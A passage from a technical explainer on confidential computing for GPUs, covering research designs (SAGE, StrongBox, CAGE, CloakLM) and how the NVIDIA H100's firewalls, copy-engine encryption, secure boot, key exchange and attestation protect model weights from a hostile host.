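4. The verifier and the GPU agree on a session key, using the checksum as a short-lived shared secret. The checking program then verifies the customer's program and launches it directly, leaving the attacker no gap in which to take over.

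The deadline is meant to catch an attacker who runs altered code while calculating the checksum from a clean copy elsewhere in memory. This attack needs extra instructions, so the deadline works only if extra instructions always take extra time. The checking program must therefore be the fastest possible way to calculate the checksum and must keep the whole GPU busy. NVIDIA documents little of the A100's machine code, so Ivanov and colleagues had to decode the instruction format and write the critical part by hand.

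Their best version took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop, the shortest time they reported was 0.4966 seconds, which missed the deadline by only 0.2 milliseconds.

The checking program in that test didn't modify itself as it ran, which the complete design requires to catch an attacker who runs the code from the wrong place. With self-modification, the program used only 75% of the GPU's peak capacity, leaving spare capacity that an attacker could use for hidden work. Another version restored full use of the GPU, but the verifier then needed over eight minutes on an AMD server and 39 on an Intel one to calculate the expected answer. The researchers considered that impractical and suggested that GPU makers, who know their own chips, could do better.

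SAGE also assumes that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic when the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware. A dishonest provider could install a faster GPU and use the time saved to forge the checksum. SAGE trusts the GPU's firmware as well, so a host that can replace the firmware may not need to attack the checksum.

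SAGE's most serious gap is in protecting data after the check has succeeded. It decrypts the data into memory that a GPU program has allocated, and relies on a guarantee that NVIDIA's CUDA software gives the CPU no access to such memory. But a hypervisor can read GPU memory through a BAR without calling CUDA, so the guarantee can't block these reads, even though the paper lists them among the attacker's abilities. PixelVault failed because it relied on a similar assumption about what NVIDIA's software wouldn't do. SAGE can provide evidence of which program is running, but a fully malicious hypervisor could probably still read that program's data. So could a physical attacker who injected read requests into the bus.

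SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of GPU programs that originally ran longer than 14.24 milliseconds. This figure excludes encryption, which the researchers left to the user. The initial check took half a second on the GPU, but the verifier took 22 seconds on the AMD server and 102 seconds on the Intel server to calculate the checksum.

### StrongBox: two locks on shared memory

In phones and many other devices with Arm processors, the GPU has no memory of its own and shares main memory with the CPU. This exposes the GPU's data to the operating system, but it also makes the data easier to protect, because a circuit that protects main memory also protects the GPU's data.

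*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses two such guards. The first is a controller between the memory and everything that uses it. It is part of TrustZone, which divides an Arm processor into a normal world for everyday software and a secure world for sensitive code. The controller can block particular devices from a region of memory, but it supports only eight regions, and a GPU program's data lie in scattered pages. StrongBox therefore adds a second guard for requests from the CPU, a second stage of address translation. This stage relies on a table that a hypervisor normally uses to confine its virtual machines. StrongBox's own firmware fills in the table and can block the operating system from individual pages.

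The ordinary GPU driver stays in the untrusted operating system and prepares each task with encrypted data. When the task is ready, StrongBox locks the GPU's control registers, confirms that no hidden task is running and inspects the GPU's page table. It then decrypts the data and starts the task. When the last task finishes, StrongBox encrypts the results before unlocking the memory.

StrongBox increased the running time of six benchmark programs by between 4.70% and 15.26%, and that of the image classifier MobileNet by 19.67%. With an early version that encrypted all data between tasks, a program that solves equations in 4,094 small tasks took 37 minutes. Leaving intermediate data decrypted but locked reduced this to 52 seconds, compared with 49 seconds without protection.

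StrongBox wasn't designed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. Deng and colleagues note that most of its target devices don't run one. On a cloud server, the hypervisor controls the second stage of address translation, so it could restore access to the pages that StrongBox blocks. StrongBox also trusts all the software in the secure world and doesn't defend against physical attacks. While a task runs, its data are in plaintext in ordinary memory chips, where someone with the right equipment might read them.

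### CAGE: a table that the hypervisor cannot edit

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) removes the dependence on the hypervisor. It adds two worlds to TrustZone's two. The realm world contains realms, Arm's version of confidential VMs, and the root world contains the Monitor, a small firmware program with the highest privileges. Each page of physical memory belongs to one of the four worlds, and the hardware applies these rules:

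| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Secure world | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Realm world | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Root world | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A circuit applies them through a granule protection check. For every access to a physical address, it checks a granule protection table to find which world the page belongs to, then allows or blocks the request. A hypervisor in the normal world can point its page tables at any physical address, but the request still has to pass this check. The table is in root memory, and only the Monitor can change it or the registers that switch the check on.

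Arm's equivalent of the IOMMU can apply the same check to devices. But standard CCA treats the GPU as an untrusted device in the normal world, so the GPU can't reach a realm's data either. *CAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) solves this by giving the GPU a different table from the CPU's. While the GPU works for one customer, its table marks that customer's realm memory as normal and almost everything else as root. The tables for the CPU and other devices still mark those pages as realm memory. The GPU can then use that customer's data but not another's, and the hypervisor can use neither.

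The normal GPU driver still does most of the setup by building a stub task, which has the right structure but no sensitive data. The Monitor locks the GPU's registers, checks the customer's signature on the program, and replaces the empty buffers with real ones inside the realm. It starts the task only after confirming that the GPU isn't running anything else.

If a malicious hypervisor tries to read a protected page directly, the granule protection check blocks the read. The hypervisor could try to use an old permission cached by the CPU, but the Monitor clears these whenever it changes a table. It could also send the GPU a program that reads another customer's memory, but the GPU's own table would block that. Denial of service and side channels are out of scope. Because the Monitor is firmware, the protection also depends on secure boot to keep the machine's owner from replacing it.

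CAGE covers some physical attacks that StrongBox does not. CCA can encrypt main memory, which protects against cold-boot attacks, where an attacker restarts the machine or removes its memory chips and reads the data left in them.

Wang and colleagues report an average overhead of 2.45% on six benchmarks, with a range of 0.58% to 5.31%. No CCA hardware was available, so they tested the security functions on a simulator, with a test device in place of a GPU. They measured speed on an older Arm board with a real GPU, replacing each missing CCA operation with one that should take about as long. The board couldn't perform granule protection checks, so the figures include the overhead of managing the tables but apparently not the overhead of checking them at every access.

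CAGE covers only GPUs that share the CPU's memory, though its developers later extended the design to FPGAs (chips whose circuits a customer can reconfigure). *ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues) also extends CCA to GPUs and FPGAs. According to Wang and colleagues, ACAI's realm has to contain the whole GPU driver, which adds a great deal of code for the customer to trust. If a GPU has its own memory, a check only on the CPU's side would leave the bus as open to injected requests as it is in HIX.

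### CloakLM: making stolen memory hard to read

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) accepts that an attacker may obtain the contents of GPU memory and tries to make those contents useless. Programs such as vLLM normally store a model's weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order the model uses them. An attacker with a raw copy can use that order to reassemble the model.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in 2 MB pages, which it can reshuffle periodically. The serving program still works without changes because the GPU's page tables point to the right data. CloakLM also fills the PCIe bus's idle capacity with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data across it.

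The researchers copied the memory of a GPU that was running a language model and tried to put the pages back in order. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it. CloakLM had no measurable effect on the model's speed, and each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. Their attack grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known answer. But the weights within each page stay in plaintext, so an attacker with a closely related public model might be able to match pages by their contents instead.

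CloakLM trusts the host operating system, the hypervisor and the GPU drivers on the serving machine. It defends against attackers outside that software, who might be on another server, on a neighbouring GPU or using a probe on the bus. Jain and colleagues say that their goal is to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and that anyone who can read the GPU's page tables can defeat the defence. A malicious hypervisor could therefore use the tables to undo the shuffle. A physical attacker who obtained only the raw memory would find this much harder, but the data would not be encrypted.

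### The hardware beneath the software

Honeycomb, SAGE, StrongBox and CAGE don't change the GPU, but each needs hardware to protect its code from the attacker. Without SEV-SNP, an attacker could patch Honeycomb's monitors as easily as any driver, and the same would be true of SAGE's verifier without SGX. StrongBox depends on TrustZone, and CAGE depends on the granule protection check. CloakLM comes closest to protection by software alone, but it has to trust the hypervisor.

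"Software protection" here means that software sets the rules and hardware controls who can change that software. This makes the rules easier to improve, but the hardware protects only what it can reach. On a phone, the CPU's memory protection covers the GPU's data because the CPU and GPU use the same memory chips. That protection doesn't extend across the bus to a server GPU with separate memory, so the customer needs either a trustworthy path to the GPU or a check inside it.

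## The NVIDIA H100: which routes into protected memory are blocked

NVIDIA built the H100's memory access check into the GPU. In confidential mode, the chip blocks all outside access to most of its memory and limits what its own engines can send out. The firewalls control access to the memory but don't encrypt it, so the customer's programs still work on plaintext at full speed.

NVIDIA has published only part of how this works. In *About CE and SEC2*, a thread on its developer forum, a user asked how the copy engine and the SEC2 security processor handle decryption. The answer was that both terms are internal names for "silicon primitives" and that NVIDIA doesn't document them further.

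The fullest description of the memory layout comes from NVIDIA's patent application on protecting code and data, which the US patent office was still examining in April 2026. A patent application may describe designs that the company never built, and at least one detail in this one seems to differ from the H100. The application allows SEC2 to encrypt outgoing data, which SEC2 can't do on the H100.

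### A large protected region and a small open one

NVIDIA's application divides GPU memory into three parts. The largest is the protected region, which holds a model's weights, the customer's data and the results. The second, the access-controlled region, is reserved for the GPU's trusted firmware and hardware. The customer's programs can't access it, so a bug in one of them can't damage the data the firmware relies on. The third part is open to other devices.

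The open part mostly holds data that is already encrypted. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that the H100 uses it for commands on their way to the GPU and for staging buffers in transfers between GPUs.

In the application's example, the protected region gets 95% of the memory and 5% stays open, which would be 76 GB and 4 GB on an H100 with 80 GB. The product does have this division, though the actual figures may differ. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_conf_compute_mem_size_info* documents a function that returns the sizes of the protected and unprotected memory.

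In one version of the design, all GPU memory starts out protected, and the guest driver then unprotects a single contiguous block if it needs one. This default is safer because all the memory stays protected if the driver skips that step. The customer can change the block's size only until a program first allocates memory, because scattered allocations might leave no contiguous space of the right size.

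### Why the firewalls work in both directions

Blocking requests from outside the GPU stops the host from reading or overwriting the weights. But the GPU's own engines could still copy the weights out of protected memory, as they could with protected films.

The H100 also restricts writes from protected memory to the open region. Without this restriction, a programming error could make a GPU program write part of its KV cache to the open region, where the host could read a user's conversation without accessing protected memory. On the H100, the faulty write triggers a memory fault, and the data stays in protected memory.

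According to NVIDIA's application, the outward restriction is meant to stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in the protected software to leak data. On the A100, the restriction also had to contain programs that the host had altered. The H100 receives its programs encrypted and authenticated, so the host can't alter them unnoticed. The remaining danger comes from the customer's mistakes and from hostile code that the customer unknowingly installs.

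The following table summarises the rules in confidential mode.

| Origin of the access | What the hardware does | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|
| CPU software using BAR0, the window onto the control registers | Hides most registers | A limited set for managing the GPU |
| CPU software using BAR1, BAR2 or PRAMIN, the windows onto GPU memory | Blocks reads and writes in the protected region | Access to the open region |
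| Another GPU, over NVLink | Blocks reads and writes in the protected region | Access to the open region |
| Copy engine | Encrypts data leaving the protected region; decrypts and authenticates data entering it | Plaintext copies that stay within one region |
| Compute engine | Blocks writes outside the protected region, and probably reads too | Normal work inside the region |
| SEC2 | Verifies or decrypts incoming data and commands | Setting up secure channels and wiping memory |
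| GSP, the processor that manages the GPU | Encrypts and decrypts its exchanges with the guest driver | Start-up, management and error reports |
| Software reading the performance counters | Disables the counters | Nothing, except in a separate developer mode |
| Management controller | Blocks every path to customer data | Basic information about the card's health |
| Debugging port | Disables the port | Nothing |
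| Host resetting the GPU | Locks the memory until firmware has wiped it | A reset at any time |

### Registers and memory windows

Protecting only the memory would leave a serious gap, because registers control much of the hardware. Zhu and colleagues emptied the instruction cache on their Tesla card using only a few undocumented registers. An attacker could do far more with a register that moved the boundary of the protected region or restarted an engine with different settings.

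NVIDIA therefore added a circuit called the BAR0 decoupler, which limits which registers CPU software can see. It is meant to hide every register that could compromise the confidentiality or integrity of the customer's work, while leaving the host enough control to manage the GPU. When Gu and colleagues scanned BAR0 in confidential mode, almost every address returned zero. NVIDIA hasn't published what the registers that are still visible do, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they are all harmless.

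BAR1 and BAR2 provide access to the GPU's memory instead of its registers. NVIDIA's application lists both among the interfaces that can't reach the protected region, along with PRAMIN (another window onto GPU memory) and direct links between chips. The GPU's memory management unit can enforce this by checking an identifier that shows where a request came from. If the request came from outside and its address lies in the protected region, the unit returns a fault or another error.

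The identifier only has to distinguish the PCIe interface from the engines inside the GPU, so the guest driver also loses direct access to most of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues report that the driver can no longer use BAR2 to read and write protected memory, so it has the GSP move the data through an encrypted staging buffer. They also report that the driver can't directly read the buffer in which the GPU records memory faults, because that buffer is now in the protected region. The GSP encrypts each fault report and copies it to memory the driver can reach.

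### Other GPUs and other devices

A hostile host could also try to read the weights with a second GPU. It might rent one to itself, connect it to the customer's GPU over NVLink, and run a program on it that requests the customer's memory. The NVLink firewall blocks these requests at the customer's GPU, so controlling the second GPU doesn't let the host read the weights.

According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the firewall also stops a program on one GPU from using a memory address to access another GPU's memory, even if both GPUs serve the same confidential VM. To transfer data, the first GPU's copy engine encrypts it and writes it to the second GPU's open region. The second GPU's copy engine then decrypts it into that GPU's protected region. A later mode for eight Hopper GPUs leaves this traffic unencrypted.

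Ordinary GPUs can also exchange data directly over PCIe. Confidential mode doesn't support this, so all GPUs in the same confidential VM need NVLink connections.

### How the copy engine encrypts data

The customer still has to get a model into the protected region and answers out of it. The copy engines do most of this work. NVIDIA's application gives them a fixed rule for each combination of source and destination:

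- From protected to open memory, the engine encrypts the data.
- From open to protected memory, it decrypts the data and checks that nobody has changed them.
- Within either region, it can copy the data as they are.

In the application, hardware logic applies the first two rules, so a command can't copy data out of the protected region unencrypted. The third rule is harmless because the data don't cross the boundary.

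The hypervisor still fills in the IOMMU's table, so it can influence where the copy engine's output goes in main memory. Redirecting the output gives the hypervisor only ciphertext, which it could already read in the staging buffer.

The H100 encrypts data with AES-GCM, which takes the data, a 256-bit key, and a 96-bit number called an initialization vector. It produces the ciphertext and an authentication tag, a short code that depends on both the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key. If someone has changed the ciphertext, the tags don't match and decryption fails.

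AES-GCM turns the key and the initialization vector into a stream of bits that looks random. It combines each bit of the stream with one bit of the data, giving 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. For example, if a block of weights begins with 0110 and the stream begins with 1010, the ciphertext begins with 1100. The receiver generates the same stream, combines it with the ciphertext in the same way, and gets 0110 back.

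The two sides must never use the same initialization vector twice with one key, because the next block would then be encrypted with the same stream. Suppose that block begins with 0011, which gives the ciphertext 1001. Combining the two ciphertexts cancels out the stream and gives 0101, the same result as combining the two original blocks. An attacker who knows the first block, perhaps because it comes from a published model, can combine it with 0101 to recover the second block, 0011, without the key.

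To avoid this, the two sides use a counter as the initialization vector and increase it with every message. Gu and colleagues found that all the channels on one copy engine share the same keys, so separate counters could still produce the same vector by chance. NVIDIA's application describes preventing this by using part of the vector to identify the channel and the rest to count the channel's messages, which allows for 2⁶⁴ channels with 2³² messages each. A channel that has used all its vectors must be replaced, and once all the channels have been used, the software changes the key.

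The H100 also limits what any one key protects. It has eight logical copy engines, the units that control the transfers. Each engine uses one pair of keys for the core of the guest driver and another pair for the customer's programs, with a separate key for each direction. The copy engines therefore use 32 keys in total, and the GSP and SEC2 have six each.

### How counters defeat a replayed message

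The counters also stop the host from replaying a recorded message. Suppose a customer loads a set of weights, finds a dangerous flaw in the model, and replaces them with a corrected set. The host can't create a valid message to restore the flawed weights, but without the counters it could resend its copy of the old one.

1. The guest driver encrypts the old weights as message 41. The copy engine's own counter is also at 41, so the tag matches. The engine accepts the weights and moves its counter to 42.
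2. The driver sends the corrected weights as message 42. The engine accepts them and moves its counter to 43.
3. The host puts the recorded message 41 back into the staging buffer. The engine tries to decrypt it with the number 43, the tag doesn't match, and the decryption fails.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver ignores any initialization vector that comes with the message and uses its own. Otherwise the host could send the number 41 along with the old weights. In NVIDIA's application, the copy engine keeps its counter in the protected region, where the host can't set it back to an earlier value.

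The same check detects a missing message. If the host deleted message 42, the engine would use the number 42 to decrypt message 43, and the tag would not match.

The application also reveals a weakness in the order of these steps. The copy engine writes decrypted data into protected memory before it finishes checking the tag, and leaves the data there if the check fails. It writes the data early because it can't verify the tag until it has processed the whole transfer, and the chip may not have room to hold everything until then.

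This matters because an attacker can change chosen bits without knowing the key. In the example above, changing the ciphertext from 1100 to 1101 would change the weights from 0110 to 0111. The tag would expose the change, but the altered weights would already be in GPU memory. In the application's design, the guest driver must erase them and make sure that nothing uses them. If the H100 works this way, the hardware detects the tampering, but the customer depends on correct software to prevent its effects.

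### Can compute engines read outside the region?

The compute engines run the customer's programs. NVIDIA's descriptions agree that these engines can't write outside the protected region in confidential mode, but differ on whether the engines can read outside it.

The abstract of NVIDIA's patent application mentions only a ban on writing, but elsewhere the application describes engines that can't access any other memory once they have accessed the protected region. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that all engines except the copy engines "are blocked from reading or writing outside" this region. Gu and colleagues also describe a ban on all outside access, but their account is not independent confirmation because they couldn't observe the engines directly and relied partly on NVIDIA's patents.

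The stricter rule seems more likely for the H100, since Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud were describing the product, while the application covers several possible designs. But their statement must be a simplification, because SEC2 and the GSP aren't copy engines and both have to read staging buffers outside the protected region.

The difference for confidentiality is fairly small, because a ban on writing already stops a program from copying the weights out. Reading can still leak a little. If a program uses a secret number to choose which address in main memory to read, the host may be able to work out the number from the request.

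The difference matters more for integrity. In the earlier hospital example, the model refers a patient to a specialist if the score is above 5. Suppose a bug makes the program fetch the first weight from the open region, where the host has written a 0. If compute engines can read there, the score falls from 10 to 4. The copy engine encrypts and authenticates the 4 like any other result, and the patient doesn't get a referral. If the hardware blocks the read, the program stops with a fault instead of returning a wrong score.

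The ban on reading protects customers whose programs contain mistakes. If only writing were banned, the host still couldn't feed false data to a correct program, because the program would never read it. The ban on reading also means that everything a program uses has come through an engine that can authenticate it.

Another gap is that some of the application's rules, as worded, apply only after an engine has accessed the protected region, so a program might be able to read open memory first. This is probably not a practical problem on the H100, because the copy engine decrypts the customer's programs into the protected region before they run. A compute engine therefore has to access the region to fetch its first instruction.

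### SEC2 and the GSP

SEC2 and the GSP are small processors that run firmware signed by NVIDIA and belong to the trusted computing base. In NVIDIA's application, trusted components like these may have full access to the customer's data, so the firewalls offer little protection if the processors' firmware is faulty or malicious.

The GSP starts and manages much of the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that it communicates only with the core of the guest driver and can both encrypt and decrypt. SEC2 also accepts work from the software that customers' programs use directly.

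SEC2 solves a problem that the firewalls create. The guest driver normally gives a copy engine work by writing commands into a queue and then signaling the engine. In confidential mode, the queue has to be in the protected region, or the host could change it. But the firewalls stop the driver from writing there, and the driver can't use a copy engine to deliver the first commands because the engine doesn't have a secure queue yet.

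The driver therefore puts the first commands in open memory, where the host can read them, and signs them with a session key. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the commands only if they are unchanged. These commands contain no secrets. They set up queues inside the protected region. The copy engines can then fetch encrypted commands, decrypt them there and run them.

Gu and colleagues traced this process for the part of the driver that moves data automatically between main memory and GPU memory. The encrypted commands include those that write the GPU's page tables, which prevents an attacker from mapping a customer's memory into the attacker's own channel, as Volos and colleagues described. Gu and colleagues expect NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software to use similar protection when it submits work, but this is less certain.

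SEC2 also wipes memory that the customer's software no longer needs. It requires a signature on the wipe commands too, so the host can't shorten the list of pages to wipe.

### Performance counters and the management controller

Some routes reveal information about the data without giving access to the memory. Performance counters record events such as memory accesses to help developers find out why a program is slow. A host that reads them many times a second might learn when a language model starts a new word, or how much work a prompt requires. The H100 disables the counters in confidential mode. NVIDIA's application covers blocking both the normal route through the CPU and the separate route through the management controller, because either would expose the same information.

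Developers need the counters, so NVIDIA offers a separate mode, CC-DevTools. Its descriptions of this mode conflict. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on the H100 describes it as full confidential mode with exceptions for the developer tools, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the protections as off. It is safer for customers to assume the protections are off and keep real data out of this mode. The attestation report shows which mode the GPU is in.

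Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's GPUs also block any path from the management controller to customer data, leaving the controller only anonymous information about the card's health. They don't specify what that information is. If it includes temperature or power consumption, the host could still see roughly when the GPU is busy, but it could learn about as much by measuring the server's electricity use.

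The H100 also disables JTAG, a standard port that engineers use to test and debug chips by examining their internal state. Leaving it on could have let an attacker bypass the other firewalls.

### Resetting the GPU

The host can reset the GPU and turn off the firewalls, but the H100 wipes its memory before the host can read any weights left there. NVIDIA's white paper describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory during the reset. Firmware then wipes the memory and the chip's internal state, sets up the firewalls if the GPU is starting in confidential mode, and finally opens the PCIe connection. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that the BARs stay completely blocked until the wipe is finished, regardless of the GPU's previous or next mode.

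The host can therefore use a reset to interrupt the customer's work at any time, but not to recover the data.

### A hypervisor tries to steal a block of weights

Suppose a customer has loaded a language model onto an H100 in confidential mode, and a malicious hypervisor tries to read one 2 MB block of the model's weights. The hypervisor has the block's address in the protected region. Passthrough gives it access to the GPU's BARs, and it controls the rest of the server. It tries each route in turn.

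1. **Memory windows.** The hypervisor reads the address through BAR1. The PCIe firewall blocks the request. BAR2 and PRAMIN give the same result.
2. **Control registers.** It tries to change the boundary of the protected region through BAR0. The decoupler should hide the necessary register, so the boundary stays where it is.
3. **Open GPU memory.** It reads the whole open region, which the firewall permits. It finds encrypted commands and perhaps some encrypted data for other GPUs, but no plaintext weights.
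4. **Staging buffer.** It looks through the main memory that the guest driver used to deliver the model. If it was quick enough to copy the buffer, it has the right 2 MB in encrypted form. It also knows roughly how much data the driver sent, and when.
5. **Copy engine.** It tries to order a copy of the block to main memory. The copy engines' queues are in the protected region, so it can't add a command there. It can reach SEC2's queue, but it can't sign a command, and SEC2 rejects the forgery. Even a successful order to the copy engine would have produced only ciphertext.
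6. **Replay.** It sends the recorded block back to the GPU, hoping that the copy engine will decrypt it somewhere more useful. The counter has moved on, so the authentication fails.
7. **Compute engine.** It looks for a way to make the customer's program write the block to open memory. It can't change the program without failing authentication. If the program contains a suitable bug, the write causes a fault.
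8. **Second GPU.** It requests the block over NVLink from another GPU under its control. The NVLink firewall blocks the request.
9. **Management controller.** It learns that the card is healthy. The performance counters and the debugging port are off.
10. **Reset.** It restarts the GPU without confidential mode and reads the address again. This time the firewall lets the request through, but the firmware has already wiped the memory.

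The hypervisor can get only an encrypted copy of the weights, from the staging buffer. It can keep that copy indefinitely, but the reset in step 10 destroyed the GPU's session keys. The hypervisor could decrypt the copy only if it had stolen the right key from the confidential VM during the session.

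## Starting the H100: who sets the firewall and how a customer checks it

The host controls whether the H100's firewalls are on, even though they are meant to keep the host out. According to NVIDIA, the hypervisor sets the GPU's mode when it prepares a server for a customer, using commands sent over PCIe or through the management controller. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* gives a one-line command that an administrator can use to change the mode of every GPU in a server and reset them all.

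Leaving this choice to the host is practical because the owner rents the same GPU to many customers, and some of them need features that confidential mode lacks. NVIDIA (2025) lists dozens of CUDA functions that don't work in this mode and also rules out direct transfers between the GPU and a network card.

The host controls the GPU's mode, but the protection still works because the host can't change the mode while the GPU holds a customer's data, and the customer can check the mode before sending any data.

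### Changing the mode

The GPU stores the setting in an EEPROM, a memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Gu and colleagues note that a new setting takes effect only after the next reset. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that such settings have an active value, which applies until the GPU restarts, and a persistent value, which applies from the next start onwards.

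If a hypervisor turns confidential mode off while a language model is answering prompts, only the persistent value changes, so the firewalls stay on and the model keeps running. The hypervisor has to reset the GPU to make the new value active, and the reset wipes the weights, prompts and session keys before the GPU restarts without firewalls.

The reset protects the data already on the GPU, but the customer has to check the GPU again before sending it more data. If the customer's service crashes and an automatic script reloads the model without this check, the script may send the weights to a GPU that no longer protects them.

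### From power-on to a running GPU

The host could avoid the wipe if it could replace the firmware that performs it. The H100 therefore runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware prevents anyone from modifying the firmware between loading and the next reset.

The GPU's processors start one after another, and each checks the firmware of the next. According to an NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, the order is an external security chip (if the board has one), the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP and then SEC2. Gu and colleagues traced much of this sequence through NVIDIA's open driver code.

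1. The external chip starts first. It controls the flash memory that stores the FSP's firmware, and it authenticates that firmware.
2. The FSP starts from code in read-only memory on the GPU, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code authenticates the FSP's firmware a second time.
3. The guest driver places two firmware images for the GSP in main memory. It sends the FSP the address of the smaller image, along with a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature.
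4. The FSP copies the smaller image, checks its signature and starts it on the GSP.
5. This small program sets aside GPU memory for the main GSP firmware, copies it there, checks it and starts it.

The images in step 3 have to pass through memory that the host can read and change, because the GPU can't access the confidential VM's private memory. The host gains little by reading them, since they contain firmware and none of the customer's data. If the host changes an image, the signature no longer matches and the GPU doesn't start.

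A compromised host might instead try to swap the image after the check succeeds but before the GPU runs it. This fails because the GPU first makes its own copy, then checks and runs that copy, so later changes to the original have no effect.

The driver also supplies the public key for the signature check, so the FSP must have some way to recognise NVIDIA's key, such as a fingerprint stored in the chip. Otherwise, a host could sign its own firmware and send the matching key. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't describe how the FSP recognises the key.

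The signature can't stop the host from loading an older image that NVIDIA also signed. The customer has to detect that later from the attestation report.

### Which processor turns the protection on?

Public sources disagree about which processor sets the firewall. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud said in their 2023 talk that the FSP does it, while NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues find the evidence for SEC2 persuasive enough to include the job in their list of its functions, but they can't observe either processor directly. They suspect that NVIDIA moved the job from one processor to the other as the design changed.

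The boot order gives some support to the view that the FSP sets the firewall, at least for the first step. In NVIDIA's account, firmware sets up the firewall before it enables PCIe. The guest driver needs PCIe to deliver the GSP's firmware, and according to the forum thread, SEC2 starts after the GSP, so SEC2 would start too late to set that firewall unless it runs some code earlier. According to the Linux kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in the secure boot of Hopper GPUs, although it did on Ampere.

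The sources also disagree about where the attestation report comes from. Gu and colleagues attribute it to SEC2, but the engineer in the forum thread says a separate partition of the GSP signs it.

Gu and colleagues argue that which processor sets the firewall makes no difference to security, because all these processors are inside the trusted computing base. That is right for a customer, who has to trust them all. The distinction matters more to a researcher looking for flaws, who needs to know which firmware to study.

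### Agreeing on the keys

Once the GSP is ready, it and the guest driver must establish a shared secret, even though the host carries every message between them. They use SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating a device and setting up an encrypted session with it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the session begins with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a channel that others can read.

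A small example shows how. Both sides know the numbers 5 and 23, and so does the host.

1. The guest driver picks the secret number 3. It calculates 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10.
2. The GSP picks the secret number 7. It calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
3. The driver raises the 17 it received to its own secret power. 17³ = 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14.
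4. The GSP does the same with the 10 it received. 10⁷ = 10,000,000, which also leaves 14.

Both sides now have the number 14, which never crossed the bus. The host could read only 10 and 17. With numbers this small, it could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real exchanges use numbers too large for this to be feasible.

The host could still try to pose as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU, sharing a different secret with each. SPDM counters this by having the GPU sign its part of the exchange. The host can't produce that signature because it has no key that NVIDIA has certified.

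The driver and the GPU derive all their other keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues found 44 of them.

| Engine | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Requests from the driver and the GSP's replies | 2 |
| GSP | Memory transfers to and from the driver | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of memory faults, with one key for each of two fault types | 2 |
| SEC2 | Data and commands from customers' programs | 2 |
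| SEC2 | Data and commands from the driver | 2 |
| SEC2 | Orders to wipe memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | Transfers on eight engines, in two directions, for programs and for the driver | 32 |

In each of SEC2's pairs, one key encrypts data and the other signs it. All six keys protect messages to SEC2, since it can't encrypt anything to send back. Separate keys stop the host from moving a valid message from one channel to another, where it might have a different effect.

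A GPU driver normally shuts the device down when no program is using it. In confidential mode this would destroy the keys, and the GPU won't start a new session until it is reset. Customers therefore run a background service that keeps the driver loaded. Google Cloud warns them not to restart this service, because a restart can break the secure connection and force a reboot of the virtual machine.

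### Checking the GPU before using it

The customer runs a verifier, a program that checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report, to confirm that the device is a genuine GPU with unaltered firmware. The verifier can run inside the confidential VM or send the evidence to an online service, such as NVIDIA's.

The check starts from a secret key that NVIDIA burns into each H100 during manufacture, using fuses that can be set only once. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of certain firmware to create a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. A measurement is a hash of firmware or configuration, so even a small change gives a different value. If someone changes the firmware used to create the attestation key, the key changes too.

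Gu and colleagues describe what the verifier then does.

1. It collects five certificates. Each certificate is a signed statement about who owns a public key. They form a chain from the GPU's attestation key, through the key in its fuses, up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. It replaces the root certificate with a copy of its own. The last three certificates come from the driver, and a compromised driver could otherwise supply a whole false chain.
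3. It checks every signature in the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 records with measurements, plus the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
5. It downloads two signed files from NVIDIA with the correct measurements, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. It compares them with the measurements in the report.

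The verifier also has to make sure that the report is new, or the host could record a good one and present it again after changing the GPU. The verifier sends a random number with its request, and the GPU includes this number in the signed report, so an old report will contain the wrong number.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results the verifier reports at the end, including whether the random number matched, whether secure boot was on and whether the GPU's debugging facilities were enabled.

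If the checks pass, the customer marks the GPU as ready. In full confidential mode, the guest driver refuses all work until then. But a user can set this mark by hand, and Google Cloud's instructions give a command for doing so after each reboot. Neither the GPU nor the driver checks whether the customer had good reason to set it.

A check at start-up describes the GPU only at that moment. In another forum thread, *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, a user was querying the GPU's mode from the host. The reply was that the query should be run from the guest because the host is untrustworthy, and that a customer concerned about security should repeat the full attestation periodically while the work is running.

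### The guest driver is missing from the report

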